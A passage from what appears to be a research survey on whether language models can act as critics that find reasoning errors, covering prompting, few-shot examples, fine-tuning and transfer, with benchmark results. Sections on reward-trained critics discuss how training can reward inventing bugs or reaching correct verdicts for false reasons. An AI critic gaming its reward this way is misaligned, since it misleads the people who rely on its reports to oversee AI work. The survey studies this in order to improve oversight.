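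Even the good transfer results fall short of what a critic needs. The answers in these tests are mostly short, so a detector can succeed without finding an invalid step in a long argument. It also always chooses from a set with exactly one correct answer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* acknowledges that the tests do not cover judging an answer on its own. A detector could rank the right answer first every time and still score all the answers to one question high and all the answers to another low. No single threshold would then separate sound work from flawed work, and a critic given one solution has no other answers to compare it with.

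## What prompts and few-shot examples bring out

The easiest way to get a model to report errors it would otherwise miss is to change the prompt. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already has and from the information in the prompt. A worked example contains several kinds of information, some of which have little to do with judging whether reasoning is sound.

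### What an example can convey

Suppose a prompt contains three short medical notes, each followed by a verdict. A model can pick up the answer format from these examples, such as replying with a sentence number. It can also pick up which mistakes count as errors, such as a wrong dose but not a misspelt name. If two of the three notes contain an error, the model may infer that errors are common. If the verdicts come with reasons, such as a comparison of the dose with the patient's weight, the examples also demonstrate a checking procedure. Only this procedure comes close to what Recchia hopes to bring out, and a user could write it as an ordinary instruction instead.

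Small wording changes can alter how often a model reports errors without giving it any new information about errors. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) collected 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 that experts had marked as sound or flawed, and tested 12 models on them without examples. Naming the "error" option before the "no error" option raised recall by an average of 16% under one wording of the question and 27% under another. Asking the model to detect errors, instead of asking whether the response was valid, raised recall by 17%. The effects varied widely between models and tasks, and precision showed no consistent trend. A similar rise after adding examples therefore doesn't by itself show that the examples taught the model anything about errors.

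The strongest models in that study reported very few errors. When the January 2024 version of GPT-4 checked GPT-4's answers to a fact-checking task, it caught only 12% of the flawed answers, but 95% of its reports were right. Since 63% of the answers were flawed, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1% and a d′ of about 1.1. So the model could somewhat tell flawed answers from sound ones, but it had a very high threshold for reporting a flaw. Rewording the prompt hardly affected the recall of strong models. Kamoi and colleagues also tried written evaluation steps, a vote over five answers from the same model, and a vote among several models, but none of these helped.

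A more specific procedure did help with a related task, solving mathematics problems. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) sorted the errors a Llama model made on 583 problems into 21 classes. It turned eight common classes into five questions for a model to consider as it worked, such as whether it had checked the conditions of each theorem it used. On 4,300 problems from the same test set, including many of the 583, Qwen3-32B gave about 692 wrong answers with the standard prompt, 596 with a general request to pay attention and 443 with the five questions. The gains were much smaller for Llama (1,111 to 1,079) and Gemma (2,058 to 2,022), and the general request made Gemma slightly worse. These scores measure problem solving, so the questions may have helped the models avoid errors without making them better at finding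 errors in finished work.

### Five models and 2,186 traces

The best-known test of whether prompting can get a model to locate errors is BIG-Bench Mistake, which Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They built it from 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, working out an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a string of open brackets in the right order. In four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise looked for the first wrong step in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most of the bracket traces. An attentive reader can therefore find these errors.

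The researchers gave five models the same three worked examples and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or "no" if there was none. Only an exact match counted. They compared three methods:

- The model reads the whole trace and gives one answer.
- The model judges each step in turn with a yes or no, and the first "no" marks the location.
- The model also judges each step in turn, but writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

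GPT-4 did best overall. The table shows how often it was right.

| Task | Average number of steps | Whole trace | Each step | Each step, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 62.3% | 65.3% | 90.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7% | 67.7% | 10.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 17.1% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
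| Average of the five | | 39.8% | 52.87% | 43.4% |

The other models' best averages were 48% for GPT-4-Turbo, 25% for PaLM 2, 16% for Gemini Pro and 15% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Gemini Pro's figure comes from the whole-trace method alone.

How well GPT-4 found errors depended heavily on the prompt. On logical deduction, GPT-4 scored 68% at locating them with one method and 10% with another, although the traces and the number of examples were the same. The low averages in the same table seemed at the time to show that language models lacked the skill, but a test using only the second method would have badly underestimated GPT-4. The experiment can't show whether the examples helped, because every prompt contained three of them.

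Tyen and colleagues also had PaLM 2 redo the first wrong step in its own traces and continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it redid a step chosen at random. PaLM 2 could often replace a wrong step with a correct one even when it could not locate the wrong step itself.

### Using mistakes to predict wrong answers

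Detecting a mistake should be easier than locating it, so the researchers also tested whether a reported mistake, wherever the model placed it, predicted a wrong final answer. They computed F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for wrong and right answers, then averaged the two in proportion to how common each was. Because 85% of the traces ended in a wrong answer, a critic that called every answer wrong would score 78.

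Averaged over the five tasks, GPT-4 scored about 82 when it judged each step, 76 when it read the whole trace and 72 when it reasoned about each step. GPT-4-Turbo reached 83 at best. The other three models averaged well below 78, the score without any checking, with every method. The best result was only about five points above that baseline, which is why Tyen and colleagues considered these methods a poor way to judge answers. False alarms also lower the score only a little, since right answers make up only 15% of its weight.

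### Why checking every step raises false alarms

A critic that judges every step has many chances to reject a sound trace. If it wrongly rejects a sound step with probability q, and its verdicts on different steps are independent, the probability that it rejects a sound trace of n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a critic has a 5% false-alarm rate per step and its verdicts are independent, it has a 64% chance of calling a sound 20-step trace flawed. Keeping the rate for the whole trace at 5% would require a rate of about 0.26% per step. Real verdicts are unlikely to be fully independent. A critic may reject every step that uses a certain notation, for example, and its false alarms then fall on fewer traces than they would if its verdicts were independent.

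False alarms also make critics worse at locating errors in flawed traces, because a critic that flags an earlier sound step misses the real error. If the first wrong step is the eleventh, a critic with the same 5% false-alarm rate will accept all ten sound steps only 60% of the time. It can therefore locate at most 60% of such errors, even if it recognises every wrong step it reaches.

GPT-4 correctly accepted 98% of the bracket traces without mistakes when it read them whole, 79% when it judged each step, and 14% when it reasoned about each step. Tyen and colleagues suggest that the more text a model generates about a trace, the more likely it is to report a mistake somewhere. That fits the drop from 98% to 79% well, because if these traces had about 24 steps, a false-alarm rate of only 1% per step would lower acceptance to 79%.

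The number of verdicts can't explain the second drop, because both step-by-step methods produce one verdict per step. An acceptance rate of 14% implies a false-alarm rate of about 8% per step, so GPT-4 must have rejected sound steps far more often after writing out its reasoning. Mistakes in that written reasoning may be one cause. The extra reasoning also helped little on flawed bracket traces, where correct location of the error rose only from 41% to 44%. The acceptance rates come from a few dozen sound traces at most, but GPT-4's acceptance of sound word-sorting traces fell in the same order, from 88% to 82% to 59%.

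### The same test on reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long trace before answering, usually with rewards for correct answers or by imitating a model trained that way. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, February 2026) reports scores for a range of these models on BIG-Bench Mistake. The last column below is the plain average of the five task scores.

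| Model | Brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Word sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 scores) | 17.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 62.3% | 35.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 15.2% | 57.2% | 76.0% | 82.9% | 2.8% | 46.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.8% | 25.0% | 78.3% | 86.8% | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.4% | 31.4% | 89.4% | 86.3% | 30.7% | 56.0% |
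| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 38.1% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 50.8% | 65.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 56.5% | 65.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 59.2% | 72.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 66.9% | 90.3% | 94.6% | 53.2% | 74.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 50.7% | 77.0% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.3% | 83.7% |

The 2023 conclusion that language models cannot find reasoning errors no longer holds for these tasks. The GPT-4 row repeats its whole-trace scores, which makes the newer models' lead look larger, but o3 also beats GPT-4's best average of 52.87% by about 31 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, beats that average by 20 points. The exception is word sorting, where even o3 gets more than a third of the traces wrong.

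The reasoning models needed only a plain instruction to do this, while GPT-4 had three examples. It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from their training to reason, because they are also newer and differ in many other ways. The two Qwen3 models make the closest comparison, since they have the same size and design, and the Instruct version answers without a long trace. They score almost the same on arithmetic and object tracking, but the Thinking version is far ahead on brackets and word sorting, which have the longest traces. Training to reason was not enough on its own, though, since the smallest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged only 27%.

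The new scores combine sound and flawed traces, but only about 12% of the traces in the four tasks that people marked are sound, so a model could reject many sound traces and still score well. The table is therefore good evidence of how well models locate errors in flawed traces, but only weak evidence of how often they reject sound ones.

### A single word

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" before going back over a step. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a prompt could produce the same behaviour in models without this training. Tsui placed an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and then let the model continue. The errors ranged from a wrong answer to a trivial question to real mistakes in solutions to harder mathematics problems. A measure called the blind spot compares how often the model went on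 to reach the right final answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model with a blind spot of 0 recovers from an error equally often whether the error is in its own reply or in the user's message. At 100%, the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, although it sometimes recovers from the same error in the user's message. The average blind spot over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. On tasks from BIG-Bench Mistake outside mathematics, the average was 62.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%, and reasoning models had little or none.

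Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with reasoning off rose from 4.5% to 79%, compared with 89% with reasoning on. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well.

This is the clearest case so far of a prompt bringing out an ability the model already has, because the word "Wait" contains no arithmetic and doesn't demonstrate how to check an answer, though it does hint that something is wrong. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so we can't tell from the scores how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. The scores are also based on final answers, so a model can succeed by recalculating without finding the error, as it could with the errors that Phan and colleagues planted.

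The models' own mistakes were again much harder to catch than planted ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, presented them as the user's, and found that the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model has the knowledge to catch. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because the prompt failed to bring it out. Either way, the large effect of "Wait" on planted errors is weak evidence of how many of its own mistakes a model would find.

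### The same model with and without examples

In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with and without examples on finding quotation errors, where a scientific paper misreports what another paper found. A model reads the citing sentence and text from the cited paper, then decides whether the source supports the sentence, contradicts it or gives too little information. The prompt with examples includes one for each of these three labels.

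They used 1,182 claims from the SciFact dataset and 222 real citations from the NealSmith dataset. Each came in two versions, one with only the cited paper's abstract and one that added ten sentences from the paper's full text. The table gives F1, averaged over the three labels, with no examples and with three examples.

| Model | SciFact, abstract | SciFact, with full text | NealSmith, abstract | NealSmith, with full text |
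|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.38 → 81.39 | 82.36 → 81.74 | 33.30 → 33.19 | 34.34 → 38.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.72 → 45.96 | 77.68 → 42.00 | 36.65 → 29.09 | 34.75 → 30.96 |
| Qwen-Plus | 75.49 → 79.16 | 70.92 → 71.89 | 35.91 → 35.26 | 38.08 → 35.95 |
| Qwen-Max | 84.94 → 83.39 | 80.61 → 81.29 | 34.43 → 31.85 | 36.20 → 33.55 |

Examples raised the score in four of the sixteen comparisons, never by more than four points, and lowered it in the other twelve. The separate score for contradicted citations, the label closest to an outright error, fell in all sixteen, although often by only a point or two.

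DeepSeek-R1's collapse on SciFact probably reflects a shift in which labels it chose. The clearest sign is in the NealSmith abstracts, where, with examples, its F1 rose from 69 to 83 for supported citations but fell from 17 to 4 for contradicted ones and from 24 to 0 for insufficient information. This pattern would fit R1 calling nearly every citation supported. The examples should have led it to report more errors instead, because two of the three labels they illustrate mark a problem with the citation. F1 combines recall and precision, so these scores can't show exactly how much sensitivity and threshold each changed.

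One trial with three examples is a narrow test, and other examples might have done better. But *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found a similar result in solving mathematics problems, where examples added little or nothing overall for strong models. It compared plain instructions with several kinds of worked solutions, including some written by strong models. Better solutions made better examples, and in some settings they beat the plain instruction, as six solutions did for Qwen2.5-72B on one test.

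Examples might help more in medicine, because spotting a wrong diagnosis takes specialist knowledge. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024) uses 3,848 clinical texts to test whether models can detect and correct five kinds of error, such as a wrong diagnosis or a wrong drug. The models of that time did well, but not as well as two doctors who did the same task. According to *MedErrBench* (2026), a later benchmark in several languages, teams working on MEDEC have often combined examples in their prompts with written reasoning, hints about the type of error or passages retrieved from medical sources. A good score for such a combination doesn't show how much the examples helped.

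None of these studies runs the experiment that Recchia proposed, which would put marked errors from several domains in the prompt and test the model on another domain. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a logical fallacy detection task, but its prompts take their 100 to 300 examples from the same dataset as the test question. "Cross-domain" in the title refers to the range of tasks. Tyen and colleagues did hold out whole tasks, but they trained a small classifier on the others instead of putting examples from them in a prompt.

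Such an experiment may exist elsewhere. It would need a task where examples from the same task help, and the quotation results suggest such tasks may be hard to find for strong models.

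## What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can add a new ability as well as bring out one the model already has. A critic that scores higher after training may have become better at telling flawed work from sound work, but it may also have changed its threshold for reporting an error, learned the required answer format, or learned which mistakes the test's labellers count as errors. Most papers report a single combined score, so separating these effects usually requires some arithmetic on the published numbers.

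### Four training methods

Training by imitation uses critiques that people have written. For a question q, an answer a and a human critique c, it adjusts the weights θ to minimise

−log p_θ(c | q, a)

summed over all the examples. This makes the human critiques more probable as outputs. The critic also tends to overlook whatever the people who wrote them overlooked.

Human critiques are expensive, so researchers often insert errors instead. They take a sound text x and make an edit e that introduces an error, which gives a flawed text x′. They know exactly what they changed, so a program can write the correct report. They then minimise

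−log p_θ("no error" | x) − log p_θ(description of e | x′)

Inserted errors may differ from natural ones in some way unrelated to soundness, and the critic may learn to spot that difference instead of unsoundness.

Another method uses a label for every step of a trace, as in Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K. The label yᵢ is 1 if step i is correct and 0 if it is not, and the critic gives a probability sᵢ that the step is correct. Training minimises

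−Σᵢ [yᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)]

The result is a process reward model, which scores each step as correct or incorrect. The labels show which steps are wrong but not why.

Reinforcement learning can work with one label for the whole piece of work. The critic writes out some reasoning and a verdict, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely. It maximises the average of

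R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise

Rewarding the critic only for its verdict lets it develop its own way of checking, but it also earns the full reward when it reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

### Imitating human critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used imitation to train models to critique summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game. The same model learned to write summaries, say whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw and revise the summary.

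The fine-tuned model wrote helpful critiques more often than similar models that were only prompted, with or without examples, but much less often than people did. The researchers were surprised by how helpful the prompted models were without training on this task, so some of the skill was available before fine-tuning.

The critiques also helped readers find flaws in summaries that people had written to be misleading. Readers found the intended flaw in 45% of these summaries when they saw the model's critiques and in 27% when they did not. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' objections valid, compared with 73% for unassisted readers, so the assisted readers were not simply accepting more bad objections.

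Saunders and colleagues then compared three abilities on a common scale: generating an answer, discriminating (saying whether an answer has a flaw) and critiquing (saying what the flaw is). The gap between discriminating and critiquing is the most relevant to oversight, because it represents flaws that a model can detect but doesn't explain. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between discriminating and critiquing narrowed as models grew. They concluded that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words.

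The gap may overstate that knowledge, because a model can reach a yes-or-no verdict from cues such as clumsy wording, which often accompany a flaw without being one. A model that relies on them will discriminate fairly well but have no specific flaw to report. The gap at least can't come from comparing a strong discriminator with a separate, weaker critic, since one model learned all the tasks.

### Rewarding critiques that people prefer

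Imitation doesn't directly reward a critic for writing better critiques than its examples. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train critics of code. In this method, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its score serves as the reward.

On code with naturally occurring language model errors, evaluators preferred the critics' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, but the critics also sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

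These results show that a trained critic can beat paid reviewers, but they don't show how much of its skill came from training. The 63% preference also doesn't separate the reasons people may like a critique, such as correctness, thoroughness or clear writing. If evaluators can't tell that a bug is imaginary, they may prefer the critique that reports it, and training will then reward inventing bugs.

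### Invented errors in proofs

A reward for correct verdicts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a proof fails at step nine, and the critic rejects it because of an imaginary gap in step four. The verdict is correct, so the critic gets the full reward. If this happens often, the critic may become good at rejecting bad proofs while giving reasons that would mislead anyone trying to repair the proofs.

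*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier for mathematical proofs whose training includes a check on its own reports, which the paper calls meta-verification. The paper credits this check with largely reducing the number of invented issues. A simple reward of this general kind would be

R = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (share of the reported issues that are real)

Under this illustrative formula, rejecting the proof for an imaginary gap in step four would earn nothing. Someone or something must judge the reported issues, but that should be easier than finding them. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about code, where confirming a reported bug takes less work than finding it.

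The DeepSeek team used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, rewarding it for finding and fixing problems before it submits an answer. Better proofs are harder to check, so the verifier needs harder training examples. The team produced these without human annotators by using more computation to verify each proof and taking the outcome as its label. This works only for errors that the verifier catches at least some of the time. If it misses a kind of error on every attempt, the proof is labeled sound, and further training teaches the verifier to accept that error.

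### Thresholds in translation checking

Research on translation allows a more direct test of whether training only moves the threshold. Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Can You Go?*, asked five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters to find critical errors in English–German translations. A critical error changes the meaning, for instance by dropping a "not" or altering a number. The team scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 when they are all correct. With p, r and f as before, and m for the share of all items that the critic flags,

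MCC = (r − f) √[p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m))]

The team estimated how strongly each untuned model favoured one verdict and corrected for this by adding a constant to its score for "error". This changes only the threshold. Combined with a majority vote over three answers, the correction raised MCC by 0.03 to 0.05, while fine-tuning raised it by an average of 0.25. A different constant might have done better, but the comparison suggests that most of the gain from fine-tuning did not come from a new threshold.

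These averages are only a rough guide, because some of the published scores are impossible. For example, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B's F1 scores on the WMT22 test set imply that it correctly flagged about 19% of all the translations, but only 5.5% of them contain a critical error.

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, fine-tuned larger models on about 170,000 translations. The table shows their MCC before and after fine-tuning. The last row gives the best score among several encoders, which are smaller models that classify text and can't follow written instructions.

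| Model | WMT21 | WMT22 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.30 → 0.51 | 0.43 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.16 → 0.43 | 0.11 → 0.87 | 0.53 → 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.95 |
| Best encoder | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Untuned models have no common bias that training corrects. Both papers suggest that these models answer "no error" too often, which fits some of them, such as the smallest one in the 2025 study, which reported almost no errors on WMT22. But other scores in the same papers imply that some models report errors too often. Two of the small models flagged more than 90% of the correct translations in WMT22, and LLaMA-3.1-8B flagged about 80%.

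GPT-4o-mini's F1 scores on WMT22 imply that, before fine-tuning, it caught about nine in ten errors and flagged about 16% of sound translations. After fine-tuning, it still caught at least 83% of the errors and flagged at most about 1% of sound translations. If it had only become more reluctant to flag translations, it would have missed far more errors, so it became better at telling flawed translations from sound ones.

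That improvement may come from learning WMT22's labelling rules, because the untuned model could already find translation errors. It scored 0.92 on SynCED-EnDe, where the labels are less ambiguous. A longer prompt, with a list of five kinds of critical error and an instruction to answer "no error" when in doubt, raised its WMT22 score from 0.43 to 0.54 and lowered the false-alarm rate to about 9%. If a written definition can provide part of the gain, some of the rest may come from finer details of that definition, which the model can learn from 155,511 labelled WMT22 examples.

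The encoder results support this reading. The encoders had no general error-finding skill that a prompt could bring out, but after training they scored 0.88 on WMT22, close to fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. A large gain on that test set is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning uncovers a hidden skill. On WMT21, which contains subtler changes of meaning, even the best fine-tuned model scored only 0.51.

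### A critic for table-reading errors

Language models often misread tables, for example by taking a value from the wrong column or skipping a row. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made at least one such mistake in 14% of its answers to questions about Wikipedia tables. Telling it not to miscite or omit anything lowered the rate only to 12.5%.

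The team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to detect these mistakes. They first trained it to imitate 2,000 judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then used reinforcement learning on 5,712 labelled passages, with a reward for correct verdicts. Its F1 rose from 69.51 to 78.16 on 3,600 passages, half of them flawed.

This score says little about the cause of the gain. On a test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound items,

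F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

so a critic that flags everything scores 67, only about three points below the untuned model. The critic described earlier, whose recall rose from 40% to 75% only because it lowered its threshold, would go from 55 to 75. That is more than twice the gain from training. Deciding between the two explanations would take the hit and false-alarm rates for each model.

Knowledge of the format probably explains less. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning made the model produce malformed verdicts, such as repeated tags. Because this problem arose during reinforcement learning, it doesn't explain the untuned model's lower score.

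Another possibility is that the critic learned to agree with Claude, which supplied both the training and test labels, though it was given the correct answer to each question when labeling the test set. The best evidence that the critic learned something useful comes from a different experiment, in which Yang and colleagues had models rewrite any passage the critic rejected. The share of correct final answers rose in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 49.5% to 54.0% on the Wikipedia tables. Without the same experiment for the untuned critic, however, it is hard to say how much of this benefit came from training.

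### One small model trained in two ways

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), a study of tractor-equipment manuals, gives a fuller account of what changed because it reports alerts on unaltered text as well as detected errors. Oksanen fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model to compare an English instruction with its translation and report any difference. The training set had 17,295 examples in 24 languages, about half with an inserted error. The test used two other manuals and 5,332 errors of six kinds.

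| Text | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 26% | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 15% | 62% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 17% | 93% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 20% | 96% |
| Missing "not" | 28% | 98% |
| Missing condition | 3% | 97% |
| All inserted errors | 19% | 91% |
| Unaltered translations | 19% | 3% |
| Harmless edits | 32% | 13% |

Before training, the model flagged 19% of the errors and 19% of the unaltered text, which is no better than chance. Afterwards it caught far more errors and raised fewer alerts, which a change in its threshold for flagging can't produce. If the unaltered translations are treated as error-free, d′ rose from about 0 to about 3.2.

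The answer format doesn't explain the gain either. Only 47% of the untuned model's answers on unaltered text followed the required format, but when Oksanen also accepted loosely worded answers, the gain for the five error types other than missing conditions shrank only from 68 to 66 points.

Few-shot prompting did much worse. With three examples in the prompt, two of them containing errors, the untuned model flagged 99% of the items it reviewed, which made it useless as a critic. Examples can accidentally shift a model's threshold for flagging errors in this way.

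Oksanen also trained a second copy of the model for a different way of checking manuals, in which the model translates each foreign version back into English and an English reader compares the result with the original. Fine-tuning on the manufacturer's manuals improved this copy's scores on standard measures of translation quality but made errors harder to see. The share of inserted errors still visible in the English text fell from 87% to 67%, excluding missing conditions, which the study could not measure reliably for this method. For weakened obligations, the share fell from 94% to 30%.

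In one case, the Estonian text said that used oil "should" go for disposal, and the fine-tuned model translated it as "must", as in the original manual. This is probably because where the English manuals say "must", the other languages often use a plain imperative. The model learned to write "must" in such instructions, whatever the foreign text said. Two copies of one model, trained on the same manuals, therefore changed in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on a subject doesn't by itself make a model better at finding errors in that subject, and it can hide errors if the training rewards the usual wording over the actual wording.

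### Labels from a model's own probabilities

The training labels in these studies came from people, other models or deliberate edits, so they could have taught the critic something new. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, obtained step labels mostly from the model itself. Their method needs a question x, a trace z that may contain errors, and the correct final answer y\*. It looks for the list v of "true" and "false" labels, one per step, that maximises

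R(v) = p(v, y\* | x, z)

where p is the probability that the untuned model assigns. In other words, it searches for labels that the model finds plausible and that also make the correct answer likely to follow. Trying every combination would take too long, since 13 steps have 8,192 possible labellings. The search instead starts from a reasonable guess and flips one label at a time. It keeps every flip that raises R and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

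On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures and properties, this search labelled 94.5% of steps correctly with Qwen3-8B. When asked directly, the same model labelled at most 69% correctly, even though the prompt included the correct final answer and the same five worked examples. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about the errors that was missing from its direct answers, and the search extracted it without changing the weights.

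Kim and colleagues then used the search to label the steps in 5,000 puzzles and fine-tuned the model on them, so that it could judge steps without knowing the final answer. On new puzzles, including longer ones than those in training, it labelled about 96% of steps correctly, up from about 66%. The only outside information the search used to produce the training labels was the final answers and the five worked examples in its prompt, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out error-finding that a model doesn't show when asked.

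The evidence covers a narrow range of errors, most of them artificial. In ProntoQA, they were made by negating true statements, such as changing "every impus is temperate" to "every impus is not temperate". On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the search reached 75%, compared with 70% for the best direct method. The researchers suggest that arithmetic is harder because finding later mistakes often requires redoing the calculation. In those cases, labeling one step "false" doesn't give the model the figure it needs to check the next.

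### What a small dataset can teach

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can produce large gains, which some would take as proof of elicitation. They would argue that a small dataset contains too little information to teach a skill as complicated as general error-finding from nothing, so if the skill appears after so little training, most of it must have been in the model already.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the 5,712 labels in Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage carry at most 714 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. (The 2,000 judgements from Claude could carry more.) Nobody could explain from scratch how to read a table and check a claim against it in 714 bytes, so the critic must have relied heavily on what the model already knew.

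Results on hidden skills support the argument less than they seem to. Greenblatt and colleagues hid a skill in a model and could often restore it with a single demonstration, which shows that a latent skill can return after very little training. But they already knew the skill was there, so their result doesn't show that every skill that appears after so little training was latent.

A shortcut also takes very little information to learn. "Report an error if the translation says 'should'" fits in one sentence, and so does a new threshold, an answer format or a list of what counts as an error. The small-data argument therefore shows only that the training didn't build a complex skill from nothing. It doesn't show whether the examples brought out a general skill or taught a simple rule that happens to work on the test.

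The manuals study shows signs of both. The checker caught 93% to 98% of word-level errors, even though different models had inserted the training errors and the test errors, so it had not just learned one model's habits. In training, the wrong numbers were double, half or 1.5 times the correct ones. In the test, the checker caught 86% to 95% of numbers that were ten times too large, but only 4% to 55% of those that were ten times too small, depending on the training run. It never caught a change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N", a unit of force. Training had not brought out a general ability to compare two figures or units, which a few lines of ordinary code can do.

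The shortcuts became clearer on real translations. The checker flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, and Oksanen found a real difference in only one. In ten of the other 19, the checker treated "tulee", the normal Finnish way to express an obligation, as a weak "should". In the remaining nine, it reported a missing "not" where the Finnish expressed the same meaning in a positive or restrictive form. Its precision on these passages was 5%, despite a d′ above 3 on the test with inserted errors.

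Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a second table critic on errors that a program had inserted. It improved on material close to its training data but got worse on financial tables and on answers from a different kind of model, while the critic trained on natural errors improved on both. They suspect the second critic had learned peculiarities of the inserted errors.

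## Transfer to domains that were not in the examples

The table critic that Yang and colleagues trained on inserted errors failed on financial tables. This was a test of near transfer, because the material was new but the format was familiar. Far transfer is even harder. Oversight also requires easy-to-hard transfer, where the subject stays the same but the problems get harder. For example, people can reliably mark errors in school algebra, and they would like a critic trained on those marks to find errors in proofs that almost nobody can check.

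### How to measure transfer

Comparing the gain in a new domain with the gain from training on that domain itself gives a measure of transfer:

transfer = (trained elsewhere − untrained) / (trained in domain − untrained)

Suppose a model scores 50 at finding errors in legal arguments. It scores 58 after training on marked errors in mathematics and medicine, or 70 if it is trained on marked errors in law instead. Training on the other subjects raises the score by 8 points, compared with 20 for training on law, so 40% of the gain transfers.

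The ratio can mislead if the score depends on the critic's threshold for reporting errors as well as its sensitivity to them. The critic described earlier raised its balanced accuracy from 67.5% to 75.5% just by reporting errors more often. If it made the same gain this way in every domain, the ratio would show 100% transfer, although its sensitivity had hardly changed. Using d′ as the score avoids this. The ratio is also unstable when training in the domain helps little. If that training raises the score only from 50 to 52, one point of noise in the "trained elsewhere" score moves the ratio by 50 percentage points.

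All the scores have to come from the same model, because a stronger model can score higher than a weaker one without any transfer. The experiment also needs a task in the same format that has nothing to do with errors. For instance, after training a critic to name the first wrong step, researchers could ask it to name the first step that contains a fraction. If it improves just as much on that task, the training may have taught it to read numbered steps and reply with a number. A single held-out domain may also resemble the training domains by accident, so holding out several in turn is safer.

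### Training on four tasks and testing on the fifth

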